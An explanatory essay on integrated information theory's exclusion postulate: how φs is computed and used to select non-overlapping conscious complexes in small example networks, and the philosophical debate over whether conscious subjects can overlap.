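# The exclusion postulate of integrated information theory as a rule for drawing boundaries

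## The boundary question and the basics of integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004) and has since revised several times with colleagues. According to the theory, to be conscious is to have a certain kind of causal organisation, which a researcher could in principle measure in a brain or any other physical system. The theory's exclusion postulate draws boundaries. A brain contains an enormous number of overlapping sets of neurons, many of which may have the relevant organisation to some degree. Under the postulate, no two overlapping sets are both conscious. The set with the most integrated information is conscious, and every set that shares a neuron with it is not.

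The exclusion postulate bears on the much older question of which collections of matter form a single thing, and whether the answer depends on who asks. People often draw boundaries for convenience. A geologist and a tax office may divide the same valley differently without either being mistaken. But if the postulate is right, each conscious system has a boundary that exists whether or not anybody draws it.

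### Two puzzles about parts and wholes

Philosophers call the first half of the question the special composition question, which Peter van Inwagen (1995) named in *The Special Composition Question*. The question is what someone would have to do to a number of separate objects to get them to compose something. According to the University of Warwick's course notes *PH251 Metaphysics Week 8*, some objects compose a further thing if they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of it overlaps at least one of them. Legs, seat and back compose a chair, and, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition*, girders, nuts and bolts compose the Eiffel Tower. It is much harder to state a general condition that covers the tower but excludes, say, the tower together with a nearby pigeon. Van Inwagen's own condition is that several objects compose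 something only when their joint activity constitutes a life, so on his view there are organisms but no chairs or towers.

The second puzzle is the problem of the many, which Peter Unger presented in *The problem of the many* (1980). A cloud can look sharply bounded from the ground, but up close its droplets thin out gradually in almost every direction, as Unger describes in the later *The Mental Problems of the Many*. Thousands of droplets are neither clearly in the cloud nor clearly outside it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the core plus any selection of them looks just as much like a cloud. A thousand borderline droplets give 2^1000 candidates, so that patch of sky seems to contain either a vast number of clouds or none. The encyclopedia's current entry, *The Problem of the Many*, extends the point to human beings, whose edges are no sharper at the scale of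 atoms.

An answer to van Inwagen's question does not necessarily settle Unger's. Someone could be sure that droplets sometimes compose a cloud without knowing which droplets compose this one. With clouds, we might blame the vagueness of the word. That explanation is harder to accept for minds, because a person looking at the sky seems to have one experience of it, not a separate experience for each slightly different set of atoms in the head. *System, Subsystem, Hive* (2016), a paper on boundary problems in theories of consciousness, describes IIT's goal as distinguishing systems that are systems in their own right from those that are systems only because someone treats them so.

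### From experience to physical units

In this report, a thing is conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. For example, there is something it is like to see a blue sky or to dream of a friend's face. This definition does not require intelligence, speech or self-awareness.

Neuroscientists usually start with the brain and look for the activity that accompanies consciousness. Tononi instead starts with experience, lists the properties that every possible experience must have, and asks what a physical thing would have to be like to account for them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version of the theory, calls these properties axioms. A property qualifies only if it is immediately evident and no one can conceive of an experience without it. Space, the flow of time and the sense of self don't qualify,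 because people can conceive of experiences that lack any one of them, and have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. The properties that do qualify are the bare existence of experience and five others.

Each axiom then becomes a postulate, a requirement on the physical units that support the experience. The theory connects the two by defining physical existence as having cause–effect power, the capacity to change other things and be changed by them.

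| Axiom | What is true of every experience | What must be true of the units |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is something, as opposed to nothing | They have cause–effect power |
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the one who has it | They have this power over themselves, within the set |
| Information | It is specific: this experience | In their current state they pick out one particular cause state and one effect state |
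| Integration | It is a whole, irreducible to separate experiences | They do so as one set, and any way of cutting the set into parts costs it some of this power |
| Exclusion | It is definite: this whole, no more and no less | They form one definite set, the one with the highest integrated information |
| Composition | It has a structure of parts and relations between them | Subsets of the units have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

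The exclusion axiom matters most here. Someone who wakes up facing a white wall experiences the whole scene in front of them, not only its left half, and not the wall behind their head as well.

The right-hand column does not follow logically from the middle one, and IIT's proponents do not claim that it does. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an inference to a good explanation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* uses the first row to show the gap. An epiphenomenalist, who holds that experience has causes but no effects, can accept that experience exists and deny that it has cause–effect power. *Integrated information theory*, a largely sympathetic review by Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), finds the exclusion axiom itself a reasonable assumption but, unlike the other axioms, not obvious from introspection.

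### Units, states and candidate systems

In IIT, every system consists of units. A unit is a component with two or more possible states that someone can observe and manipulate, such as a neuron that fires or stays silent. The grain of the units is the scale at which we define them, their states and their time steps, such as neurons over milliseconds or molecules over microseconds.

The theory requires only the units' transition probabilities, which are the chances of each possible next state given that someone has set the units to a particular current state. The units must be set, not just watched, because observation alone doesn't distinguish causes from correlations. A falling barometer makes a storm likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. Such interventions reveal cause–effect power, which has to run in both directions. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the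 Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, give the analogy of an employee who transcribes recordings of a company's board meetings. The board affects the employee, but an employee who has no way to affect the board is not part of it.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the vocabulary with a network of three units, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. The network has eight possible states, so its transition probabilities form an eight-by-eight table, which gives the chance of each possible next state for every state the network is put in. In the network's current state, A is off and B and C are on, which they write as aBC, with a lowercase letter for a unit that is off.

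A candidate system is any set of units considered as a possible conscious whole. Three units give seven candidates: a, B, C, aB, aC, BC and aBC. Two candidates overlap if they share at least one unit, whether or not one contains the other. So aB overlaps both BC, which also includes B, and aBC, which contains aB, but it does not overlap C.

Each candidate has a value of system integrated information, written φs (phi). It measures how much of the candidate's power over its own past and future disappears when one cuts the candidate at its weakest link. Tononi originally illustrated the idea with the sensor chip of a digital camera. A chip with a million light detectors can enter 2^1,000,000 different states, but the detectors do not affect one another, so someone could saw the chip into a million pieces without changing the camera's performance. As a single system, the chip therefore has no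 integrated information. In the three-unit network, φs is 0.17 for aB, 0.13 for the whole network aBC and 0.04 for the single unit a. A larger candidate does not always have a higher value, since adding C to aB lowers φs, as does removing B.

### The rule and how it hardened

Under the exclusion postulate, a set of units is conscious only if it has more integrated information than every other set that shares a unit with it. IIT's term for such a set is a complex. In the example, aB is a complex, so neither the single unit a nor the whole network is conscious, although both have some integrated information. Barrett and colleagues restate the rule for any patch of matter, which supports consciousness only if its φs exceeds that of every patch overlapping it. They add that the patches meeting this condition will typically keep shifting as the state of the matter changes.

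Sets that share no units do not compete, so the rule allows many complexes at once. *System Integrated Information* (2023), a technical companion to the current version, describes a universe of units condensing into non-overlapping complexes. A second quantity, structure integrated information or Φ (capital phi), measures how much consciousness there is. It is a sum over all the causal distinctions and relations inside a complex, and it is calculated only after the complex has been selected.

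Early versions of the theory allowed complexes to overlap. In 2004 Tononi defined a complex as a set that has some integrated information and does not lie inside a larger set with more. Under this definition, a large set disqualifies any smaller set within it that has a lower value, but a small set does not disqualify a larger set around it that has a lower value, so both can be complexes. Tononi, who described complexes as the "subjects" of experience, noted that they can overlap. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008), Balduzzi and Tononi made the measure depend on the system's current state but kept this condition. They reserved the name "main complex" for a complex whose subsets all have strictly lower values, and noted that a main complex may lie inside a larger complex with a lower value.

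The three-unit network shows what is at stake. Nothing larger than aB beats it, and nothing is larger than aBC, so the old condition would pass both and yield two subjects where the present rule yields one. (The measure has changed since 2004 as well, so the figures illustrate only the logic.)

In the third version of the theory (2014), the condition applied in both directions. Oizumi and colleagues held that only one of any group of overlapping sets can be conscious, and that each element belongs to at most one complex at a time. A single quantity determined both which set was conscious and how conscious it was. The 2023 version, by Albantakis and colleagues, uses φs for the first purpose and Φ for the second. It also allows single units as candidates, which the 2014 version had ruled out because they cannot be cut in two, and bases the rule on the general principle that "what exists is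 what exists the most."

So one can hold that consciousness is integrated information and still allow overlapping subjects, as Tononi himself did for at least four years. The claim that conscious systems never overlap is an extra commitment that needs its own argument.

### Four tests for a boundary

Albantakis and colleagues write that the quality and quantity of what exists for a system must be "observer-independent" and cannot be arbitrary. "Observer-independent" can mean several things when applied to a boundary, and a rule may satisfy some of these meanings but not others. Four tests distinguish the meanings.

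1. The boundary ignores the describer's interests. People who want different things from the same matter get the same boundary if they apply the rule correctly. The tax office's division of the valley fails here.
2. The boundary is unique. "Any dense enough set of droplets is a cloud" takes no account of anyone's interests, and it still returns a vast number of clouds.
3. The boundary does not depend on the chosen description. A physiologist can describe one piece of tissue as neurons or as molecules. Barrett and colleagues count three such choices in IIT: how to divide the matter into components, how long a time step to use, and what to count as a state. A rule passes if every choice leads to the same boundary, or if the rule itself settles which choice is correct. IIT's proponents take the second route and select the grain that makes φs highest.
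4. The system itself fixes the boundary. This asks for an intrinsic property, one that a thing has regardless of what exists or happens outside it, so that exact duplicates share it. Being the tallest person in a room is not intrinsic. Nobody's interests decide who is tallest, there is usually only one such person, and feet and metres give the same result. Yet the title changes hands when someone taller walks in.

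IIT's proponents set themselves similar standards. Oizumi and colleagues say that an experience is an intrinsic property of a complex and needs no external observer to exist. The exclusion postulate requires one definite set of units at one definite grain.

A fifth question is whether anyone can find the boundary. Europe had a definite number of trees at noon on the first day of the year 1000, though nobody counted them or ever will. Likewise, a conscious system might have a sharp boundary that no instrument or computer could locate. Critics of IIT sometimes combine objections about what people can find out with objections about whether there is anything definite to find. Barrett and colleagues, for example, object both that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system and that Φ is not well-defined for such systems. The second objection is more serious, because if the same problem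 affects φs, the quantity used to select among overlapping candidate systems, there may be no definite boundary.

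## How the rule selects a set of units, step by step

The exclusion rule compares candidates by φs, so its boundaries can be no more definite than the calculation of φs. In the 2023 version, scoring a single candidate takes more work than choosing among the scored candidates.

In the formulas below, s is the candidate's current state, e is a possible state at the next time step, and c is a possible state at the previous time step. Logarithms are base 2.

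### The candidate's power over itself

The first step treats the units outside the candidate as background conditions. These units still influence the transition probabilities. A neuron inside the candidate may fire because of a neuron outside it, but IIT counts only the causal power that the candidate has over itself.

Albantakis and colleagues treat the background differently for effects and for causes. For effects, they hold the outside units in their current state, w:

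P(e | s) = p(e | s, w)

Here p is the network's own transition probability. For causes, they need the earlier state of the outside units, which the current state may not settle. So they average over every state v that those units might have been in, and weight each one by q(v), its probability given the network's current state:

Q(s | c) = Πᵢ Σᵥ p(sᵢ | c, v) q(v)

The product has one factor for each unit in the candidate set. In a preprint of January 2023, Albantakis and colleagues still held the outside units in their current state in both the cause and effect directions. With that method, the single unit a in their three-unit network scored 0.06, compared with 0.04 in the published version, but the rule selects the pair aB in both versions.

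The second step finds the effect state and the cause state that the candidate specifies most strongly. Every possible next state e gets a value:

effect information = P(e | s) × log₂[ P(e | s) / P(e) ]

P(e) is the probability of e when the candidate's state is chosen at random. The logarithm measures how much the candidate's current state raises the probability of e above P(e), with each doubling counting as 1. The factor in front reduces the value if e is still improbable, because the candidate's power is then spread over many outcomes. For instance, raising the probability of e from 1/4 to 1/2 gives 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 0.5 intrinsic bits, or ibits.

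Every possible earlier state c gets a matching value:

cause information = R(c | s) × log₂[ Q(s | c) / Q(s) ]

Q(s) is the average of Q(s | c) over all earlier states c. R(c | s) is the probability that c came before s, if all earlier states were equally likely to begin with. It equals Q(s | c) divided by the sum of Q(s | c′) over all earlier states c′.

The states with the highest values are the candidate's effect state, ê, and its cause state, ĉ. The candidate's actual next and previous states may differ from these, since they usually depend on outside influences too. The candidate's intrinsic information is the smaller of the values for ê and ĉ.

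*System Integrated Information* uses a four-unit network to show what affects the two values. Each unit follows a fixed rule, and every state of the network leads to exactly one next state and comes from exactly one earlier state. The current state raises the probability of the next state from a chance level of 1/16 to 1, so both values are log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. If one unit follows its rule only 60% of the time, both values drop to just under 2. If that unit is instead fully reliable but duplicates another unit's rule, two different earlier states lead to the current one. Even without any randomness, the effect value then drops to 3 and the cause value to 1/2 × log₂ 8 = 1.5.

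### Cutting the candidate at its weakest link

A candidate can have high intrinsic information without being a single thing. Two reliable networks with no connection between them would score well if treated as one candidate. The third step therefore tests whether the candidate can be split into independent parts.

A permitted cut, θ, divides the candidate's units into two or more parts. For each part, it severs the inputs from the rest of the candidate, the outputs to the rest, or both. Severing a connection means replacing its signal with noise, so that the receiving unit behaves as if the sending unit were equally likely to be in any of its states. If x is a state of the units whose connections to unit j the cut severs, and y is the state of the others, then

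Pθ(eⱼ | s) = the average of P(eⱼ | x, y) over all x

and multiplying these results over all units gives Pθ(e | s) for the whole candidate. The cause side works the same way and gives Qθ.

One-way cuts matter because a two-way cut can make units seem integrated when influence runs in only one direction. For example, cutting the connections in both directions between the board and the employee who transcribes its meetings turns the transcripts into noise, so the two seem integrated. But cutting only the employee's outputs to the board changes nothing, because there are none, and one such cut is enough to make φs zero. A candidate with several units can therefore have a positive φs only if each unit can influence every other through some chain of connections inside the candidate.

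Each cut has two costs, one for effects and one for causes:

φe(θ) = P(ê | s) × log₂[ P(ê | s) / Pθ(ê | s) ]

φc(θ) = R(ĉ | s) × log₂[ Q(s | ĉ) / Qθ(s | ĉ) ]

φs(θ) = the smaller of φe(θ) and φc(θ)

These formulas have the same form as the information formulas, but they use the candidate after the cut as the baseline instead of chance. Negative results count as zero. Albantakis and colleagues take the smaller loss because they hold that a thing must have both causes and effects to exist, and that "nothing exists more than the least it exists."

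The fourth step picks out one cut, the minimum partition. It is not simply the cut with the smallest loss. Splitting one unit off from a large candidate severs few connections and so tends to cost little, even if the candidate has a much more obvious seam elsewhere. IIT corrects for this by dividing each loss by the largest loss that such a cut could cause in any network of the same size:

minimum partition = the θ with the smallest φs(θ) / N(θ)

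N(θ) = Σᵢ |Sᵢ| × |Xᵢ|

|Sᵢ| is the number of units in part i, and |Xᵢ| is the number of units whose outputs to that part the cut severs. N(θ) is therefore the number of possible connections that the cut severs. *System Integrated Information* proves that this number is the maximum loss. The reason is that noise on one input from a two-state unit can at most halve the probability of the receiving unit's state, which costs one ibit.

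The minimum partition, or "weakest link", is the cut with the lowest ratio of loss to possible connections affected. Suppose a candidate has ten units in two clusters of five. Cutting one unit's inputs affects 9 possible connections and loses, say, 0.9 ibits, a ratio of 0.1. Separating the clusters in both directions affects 50 and loses 1.5 ibits, a ratio of 0.03. If no other cut has a lower ratio, the second is the minimum partition, even though the first loses less. The candidate's φs is then the loss itself, 1.5 ibits, not the ratio.

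*System Integrated Information* compares three four-unit networks whose weakest connections are in different places. The first is a symmetrical ring, with strong connections in one direction and slightly weaker ones in the other. Its φs is 0.34, or 48% of its intrinsic information. In the second, three units interact strongly and the fourth has only weak connections to them. The minimum partition cuts only the fourth unit's outputs, and φs is 0.06, or 10%. The third consists of two tight pairs with weak connections between them. The minimum partition separates the pairs in both directions, and φs is 0.15, or 21%.

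### Two units that copy each other

The smallest network with an integrated whole has two units, A and B. At each time step, A copies B's state and B copies A's. Both are on now, so both must have been on at the previous step and will be on at the next.

When A alone is the candidate, B is background, and it is on. A will be on at the next step whether it is on or off now, so P(on | on) and P(on) are both 1, and log₂(1/1) = 0. The same is true of the past, because B was on and so A's own earlier state made no difference to A. A single unit cannot be divided, so its φs is its intrinsic information, as *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, 2025) states. A's φs is therefore zero, and by symmetry so is B's.

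The pair has no background. Its four possible states lead to four different next states, so the chance level of "both on" is 1/4. The current state raises that probability to 1, so the effect information is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. Only "both on" could have led to "both on", so the cause information is also 2 ibits.

With two units there are only three different ways to cut:

| Connection severed | Probability of "both on" after the cut | Loss φs(θ) | Connections severed, N(θ) | Ratio |
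|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Severing the connection from B to A leaves B certain to be on but makes A equally likely to be on or off. The probability of "both on" falls from 1 to 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. Severing both connections makes each unit equally likely to be on or off, so the probability falls to 1/4 and the loss is log₂ 4 = 2. The losses on the cause side are identical.

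All three ratios are 1, so the cuts tie for minimum partition. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by selecting the cut with the largest undivided loss, which makes the pair's φs 2 ibits rather than 1. This choice is surprising for a measure of the weakest link, since severing a single connection is enough to break the pair. It doesn't affect the boundary here, because the pair has a higher φs than either of its members with both values. But it doubles the pair's φs, and in a bigger network that value would determine whether the pair won against larger sets that contained it.

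The tie is not a quirk of perfect copying. Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, works out the case in which each unit copies the other correctly with probability η. A one-way cut then costs η² log₂(2η), and the two-way cut costs exactly twice as much, so the ratios tie at every level of reliability. At 75% reliability φs is 0.66. (Under the revision of φs that Mayner and colleagues proposed in 2025, the unreliable pair keeps this score but the perfect pair drops to zero, as does every fully deterministic system.)

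### Eight units, three complexes

The remaining steps turn scores into boundaries. One finds the candidate with the highest φs, declares it a complex, removes every candidate that shares a unit with it, and repeats the search among the rest:

winner of round k = the candidate within Uₖ with the highest φs

Uₖ₊₁ = Uₖ without the winner's units

U₁ is the whole network. Units in a set that has already been selected can't belong to a later one, but they continue to act as background. If overlapping candidates tie for first place, none of them counts as a complex. Oizumi and colleagues described an earlier form of this procedure in 2014. In their example, selecting the set ABC from a larger network excludes a bigger set that contains it, but the remaining units D and E still form what they call a minor complex.

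*System Integrated Information* applies the procedure to a network of eight units, A to H, at a fixed grain. Each unit is on (+1) or off (−1), and its next state depends on a weighted sum of the current states:

probability of being on next = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × weighted sum))

The number k sets how reliably a unit follows its inputs. It is 2 for units A to F and 0.2 for G and H, which makes G and H very noisy. The weights into each unit add up to about 1.

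Units A to E form a ring, with a strong connection (weight 0.45) from each unit to the next and from E back to A. Each of the five also gets one moderate input (0.225) and two weak ones (0.1 each) from the others, and has almost no influence on itself (0.025). F depends mostly on its own previous state (0.769), while G and H depend mostly on each other (0.769). All connections between these three groups have a weight of 0.033.

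Eight units give 255 candidates, and the search ends after three rounds:

| Round | Candidates in play | Winner | φs | Candidates removed, including the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | {F} | 0.49 | 128 |
| 2 | 127 | {A,B,C,D,E} | 0.12 | 124 |
| 3 | 3 | {G,H} | 0.06 | 3 |

When all eight units are off and the background is held in that state, F's weighted sum is −1, so F stays off with probability 0.881. If F were on and the other seven off, it would switch off with probability 0.254. The average of these two probabilities is 0.568, which gives an effect information of 0.881 × log₂(0.881/0.568) = 0.56. The probability that F was off before is 0.881/(0.881 + 0.254) = 0.776, which gives a cause information of 0.776 × log₂(0.881/0.568) = 0.49. F's score, φs, is the smaller value, 0.49.

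The ring is more instructive because its φs depends on the whole arrangement. If we build it one unit at a time, from {A} to {A,B} and so on, intrinsic information rises with each addition, but φs stays low until the last. A alone has almost no influence on itself, and its φs is only about 0.005. In {A,B,C,D}, strong connections run from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, but none runs from D back to the other three. Cutting only D's outputs therefore severs no strong connection and makes little difference. (*System Integrated Information* has "inputs" here, but in its own wiring the strong connection runs into the last unit, so it must be the outputs.) The shorter chains can be cut in the same way.

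Adding E completes the ring, so each of the five units now has a strong connection coming in from the ring and another going out to it. Any division of the ring, whichever directions are cut, severs at least one strong connection, so φs jumps to 0.12. Adding F, G or H as a sixth unit lowers φs, because each has only weak connections to the ring and can be separated from it by cutting only those.

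The ring therefore excludes candidates that lie inside it, such as {C,D,E}, candidates that contain it, such as {A,B,C,D,E,G}, and candidates that partly overlap it, such as {A,B,H}. These three sets all have a lower φs than the ring. Under IIT, none of them is a subject, even a dim or partial one.

G and H are a noisy version of the copy pair, and their partitions tie in the same way. When all eight units are off, the loss is about 0.03 for a one-way cut and about 0.06 for the two-way cut, so the published score of 0.06 reflects the rule for tied partitions. This score is very low, but a complex can have any score above zero. The three-unit network aBC is not a complex, even though it scores more than twice as high.

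The quantity of consciousness is Φ, which plays no part in the selection, so F is not necessarily four times as conscious as the ring even though it has four times the φs. Each causal distinction that counts towards Φ belongs to a particular subset of the complex's units. F has one such subset and the ring has 31. According to Albantakis and colleagues, a complex of n units can have up to 2^(2^n − 1) − 1 relations, which is one for F and more than two billion for the ring. A candidate can therefore be selected by a wide margin in φs and still have very little Φ.

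### When the short rule and the procedure disagree

In the short form of the exclusion rule given earlier, a complex is a candidate that has more integrated information than every other candidate that overlaps it. Mayner and colleagues define complexes this way. This definition gives the same answer as the round-by-round procedure for the copy pair, but not for every system.

Suppose a network has four units, J, K, L and M. The candidate {J,K} has a φs of 0.5, {K,L} has 0.4, {L,M} has 0.3, and every other candidate has a φs below 0.3. The candidate {K,L} overlaps both {J,K} and {L,M}, which have no units in common.

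The short rule gives one complex, {J,K}. It rules out {K,L} because {J,K} scores higher, and {L,M} because {K,L} scores higher. The procedure gives two complexes. It selects {J,K} in the first round, which removes {K,L} from the search. Nothing left scores higher than {L,M}, so the procedure selects {L,M} in the second round.

Every complex under the short rule is also a complex under the procedure. A candidate that beats every overlapping candidate stays in play until it wins a round, because none of the candidates that overlap it can win before then. But some complexes under the procedure fail the short rule. Albantakis and colleagues call beating every overlapping candidate a "sufficient requirement" for being a complex, but they don't call it necessary.

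The procedure and the short rule could disagree about the paper's three-unit network. The pair aB has the highest φs, 0.17, so the procedure selects it first and leaves C. If C's φs is above zero but below 0.13, C is a second complex under the procedure but not under the short rule, because the whole network overlaps C and has a higher φs of 0.13.

The procedure fits the rest of the theory better than the short rule does. Under the short rule, {K,L} keeps {L,M} from being a complex even though {K,L} is not a complex itself. This is hard to reconcile with the principle that what exists is what exists the most, because M is excluded from every whole by a rival that, according to the theory, doesn't exist as a whole either. The two differ more on longer chains. With five candidates in descending order of φs, each overlapping only its neighbours, the procedure selects the first, third and fifth,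 while the short rule selects only the first. Albantakis and colleagues also describe the complexes as an exhaustive division of the network, which the short rule would often not produce.

But the procedure has a drawback, which is that a set can stop being a complex because the score of a set it shares no units with has changed. Suppose that the φs of {J,K} drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the other scores stay the same. {K,L} now wins the first round and removes both of its neighbours, so {L,M} is no longer a complex.

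## The argument that conscious systems cannot overlap

The selection procedure finds the set of units with the highest φs, but it doesn't explain why the sets it removes should be unconscious. A low score can't be the reason, since the excluded set aBC scores higher than {G,H}, which is a complex. IIT's proponents therefore need to explain why sharing units with a higher-scoring set should make a set unconscious.

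### From a definite experience to a single winner

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every experience is definite. It contains what it contains, no less and no more.
2. The substrate of an experience must therefore be definite too. It is one particular set of units.
3. What exists is what exists the most.
4. So, of any overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest φs is conscious.

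The first premise is the exclusion axiom, illustrated by the example of someone who wakes up facing a white wall. In *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015), Tononi and his fellow neuroscientist Christof Koch add that an experience has a definite pace as well as definite contents. Each experience covers about a hundred milliseconds, not a few milliseconds or several hours.

The second premise moves from a claim about experience to a claim about matter, and this step needs support from outside the argument. Oizumi and colleagues call the axioms self-evident truths but the postulates unproven assumptions.

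The third premise is the principle of maximal existence, which is supposed to settle which set of units is the conscious system. Albantakis and colleagues apply it to any requirement for existence. One requirement is that a conscious system be one thing, and φs measures how far a candidate meets it, so the candidate with the highest φs has the best claim to exist. They add that if having the highest φs is the reason for saying that one set exists, it is also the reason for saying that overlapping sets do not.

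That last step is doubtful, because a set cannot need the highest φs overall in order to exist. {G,H} exists as a complex even though F and the ring both score higher. The requirement applies only among sets that share units. The principle therefore excludes aBC only if we also assume that a unit can belong to at most one existing whole, which is very close to what the argument was meant to show.

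### Occam's razor and double counting

Tononi and Koch give two reasons for thinking that a unit can belong to only one whole. (They were writing about the 2014 version of the theory, in which Φ and not φs selected the winner, but this doesn't affect the reasoning.)

The first reason given is that overlap would involve double counting. Suppose that unit A is off, and that this makes a difference to the past and future of the system ABC. According to Tononi and Koch, if A also made a difference as part of AB and as part of ABCD, we would be counting the difference it makes several times. But counting something towards several totals is not always a mistake. A salary counts towards the income of a worker, a household and a country, which causes an error only if someone adds the three totals together. Someone who believes that conscious systems overlap doesn't have to add up the differences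 A makes to each of them.

The second reason is Occam's razor, the principle that we should not posit more things than we need. Tononi and Koch say it is simpler to posit one cause–effect structure over a group of elements than many overlapping structures that would make no further difference. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, doubts that the razor applies, because parts are not separate from the wholes they belong to. For example, it is not extravagant to believe in a wall's bricks as well as the wall. This reply is reasonable about whether the parts exist, but the question is whether they are conscious, and a second conscious subject does seem to be an addition to the world in a way that a brick is not.

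Moon (2019) raises a different problem in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*. The exclusion postulate claims that only one candidate is selected and that it is the most irreducible one. Moon thinks IIT can explain the second claim. If the most irreducible cause already accounts for every difference the other candidates would have made, the others are redundant. But Occam's razor only limits causes to as many as are necessary, and that number could be two. Moon discusses the causes and effects of a single mechanism inside a system, but the same problem arises when the candidates are whole systems.

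### Two definite borders

The main objection is that the exclusion axiom does not support the exclusion postulate. Mørch develops this objection and attributes it to a 2015 talk by David Chalmers. The axiom is that an experience has a definite border. This supports the claim that a conscious system also has one, but not the claim that no other conscious system overlaps it. Bavaria lies inside Germany, yet both have definite borders.

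The objection applies even to a very permissive rule. Suppose every set of units with a φs above zero were conscious. There would be an enormous number of overlapping subjects, but each would have exactly one definite set of units as its substrate. This rule would satisfy the first two premises of IIT's argument and still violate its conclusion.

IIT's proponents could give the axiom a stronger meaning. In the 2014 version, the axiom is that there is only one experience at any given time, "rather than a superposition of multiple partial experiences." If this means that no other experience overlaps mine, it does rule out overlapping subjects. But I can't learn by introspection whether another experience overlaps mine. If some part of my brain had its own, poorer experience, I would have no access to it as a separate experience, and my own would seem just as it does now. In *The Problem with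 Phi*, Cerullo (2015) objects that we observe that we have one experience at a time, but IIT stretches this observation beyond its meaning in phenomenology, the study of experience as it seems from within. Cerullo adds that the stretched claim looks untestable, since nobody could tell whether they were part of another conscious entity.

So the axiom is either plausible but too weak, or strong enough but not self-evident. Bayne (2018) similarly argues in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* that each of the five axioms listed in the 2014 version either is not self-evident or does not constrain a theory of consciousness.

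How much the gap matters depends on how the postulates are supposed to follow from the axioms. Bayne distinguishes a deduction, as in geometry, from an inference to the best explanation, as when we see wet streets and conclude that it rained. If the exclusion postulate were deduced from the axioms, the example of nested borders would refute the deduction. But the 2023 version of the theory uses an inference to a good explanation, which can go beyond the evidence but has to be better than its rivals. A theory with sharply bounded, overlapping subjects explains equally well why each experience is definite, so IIT's proponents need some other reason to prefer theirs.

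### Is experience definite in the first place?

Experience doesn't always seem definite. We often can't tell whether we see something at the edge of our vision. In 1942, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm discussed a related case in which someone glances at a speckled hen and sees many speckles but no particular number.

Mørch gives two replies on IIT's behalf. First, a person can experience more than they can remember, describe or think about, so something at the edge of vision may be definitely present in their experience even though they can't say whether it is. Second, an experience can have vague content without being vague itself. Someone who glances at a speckled hen definitely has an experience of a large but unspecified number of speckles, perhaps between 100 and 200, rather than an experience that is indeterminate between 150 speckles and 151. Similarly, a photograph can be blurred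 without any vagueness about which photograph it is.

The second reply seems right about the hen. The first is harder to assess because it protects the axiom by appealing to definite facts that the person can't report. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the axioms are immediately evident. If people can't tell what their experience includes at its edges, it is less clear how they can tell that the edges are sharp.

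Bayne reads the exclusion axiom as the claim that consciousness is not vague, and points out that several philosophers reject this. In the *Symposium on Bayne*, an online exchange about Bayne's paper, Mørch answers that the axioms only need to be evident to introspection. Most of the philosophers Bayne cites against the axioms are physicalists, who typically distrust introspection, so their disagreement has sources other than introspection. Mørch concedes that people can also misjudge their own experience, and suggests that IIT's proponents could use experimental support for the postulates to show whose judgement is correct. This would help the exclusion axiom only if someone could test the exclusion postulate separately from the rest of the theory.

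Introspection also seems unable to rule out indefiniteness in the number of conscious subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, defend the possibility of 7/8 of a conscious subject, or of an entity that is indeterminate between one subject and seventeen. I may learn what is in my experience by examining it, but not how many subjects my brain supports.

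### If subjects are bundles of experiences

Mørch agrees with IIT that conscious systems cannot overlap but wants a better argument for it. Without some ban on overlap, the problem of the many affects most theories of consciousness. Global workspace theory, for example, associates consciousness with a brain structure that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. If such a structure is enough for consciousness, then the same structure minus any one neuron should usually be enough too.

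Earlier arguments against overlap did not depend on IIT. Jonathan Simon (2018) argued that if minds could overlap, people with more neurons would contain more minds and so matter more morally, which Simon found absurd. Pierfrancesco Basile (2010) argued that every element of an experience depends on what else we experience at the same time, so that coffee tastes slightly different in Naples and in Edinburgh. Two subjects with different overall experiences could then never share an element. Mørch finds neither argument decisive, because the first replaces one intuition with another and the second requires each element to depend very strongly on the rest of the experience.

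Mørch's own argument starts instead from the observation that no part of experience is unified in the way that the whole is. My visual experiences have something in common that sounds lack, and the redness and roundness of a tomato belong to one object. But my visual experiences have no border around them like the one that separates all my experiences from yours.

To show that this is true of every possible experience, Mørch considers what a subject is. On a view usually associated with Descartes, a subject is a thing separate from the experiences it has. On another, associated with Hume, a subject is just a bundle of experiences that occur together. The first view allows overlap, because two separate subjects could have the same experience. Mørch rejects it as extravagant, since we never observe a subject apart from its experiences and the relation between the experiences can account for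 their unity. Adding a second subject for the same experiences would be even more extravagant.

Hume's view needs an account of what makes a bundle complete. Let x ~ y mean that someone has the experiences x and y together, as parts of one overall experience. According to Mørch, a set S of experiences is a subject if it meets two conditions:

(1) x ~ y, for all x and y in S

(2) not x ~ z, for all x in S and all z outside S

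The second condition prevents arbitrary fragments from counting as subjects. If someone experiences a sound, a colour and a pain together, the sound and the colour alone are not a complete subject.

Now suppose that {sound, colour, pain} is one subject and {sound, colour} is another. By condition 1, the first subject requires colour ~ pain. By condition 2, the second requires that not colour ~ pain. These can't both be true. The same thing happens if neither subject contains the other. If {sound, colour} and {colour, pain} are both subjects, the first requires sound ~ colour and the second forbids it. Mørch takes this contradiction from Gregory Miller's 2018 paper *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*

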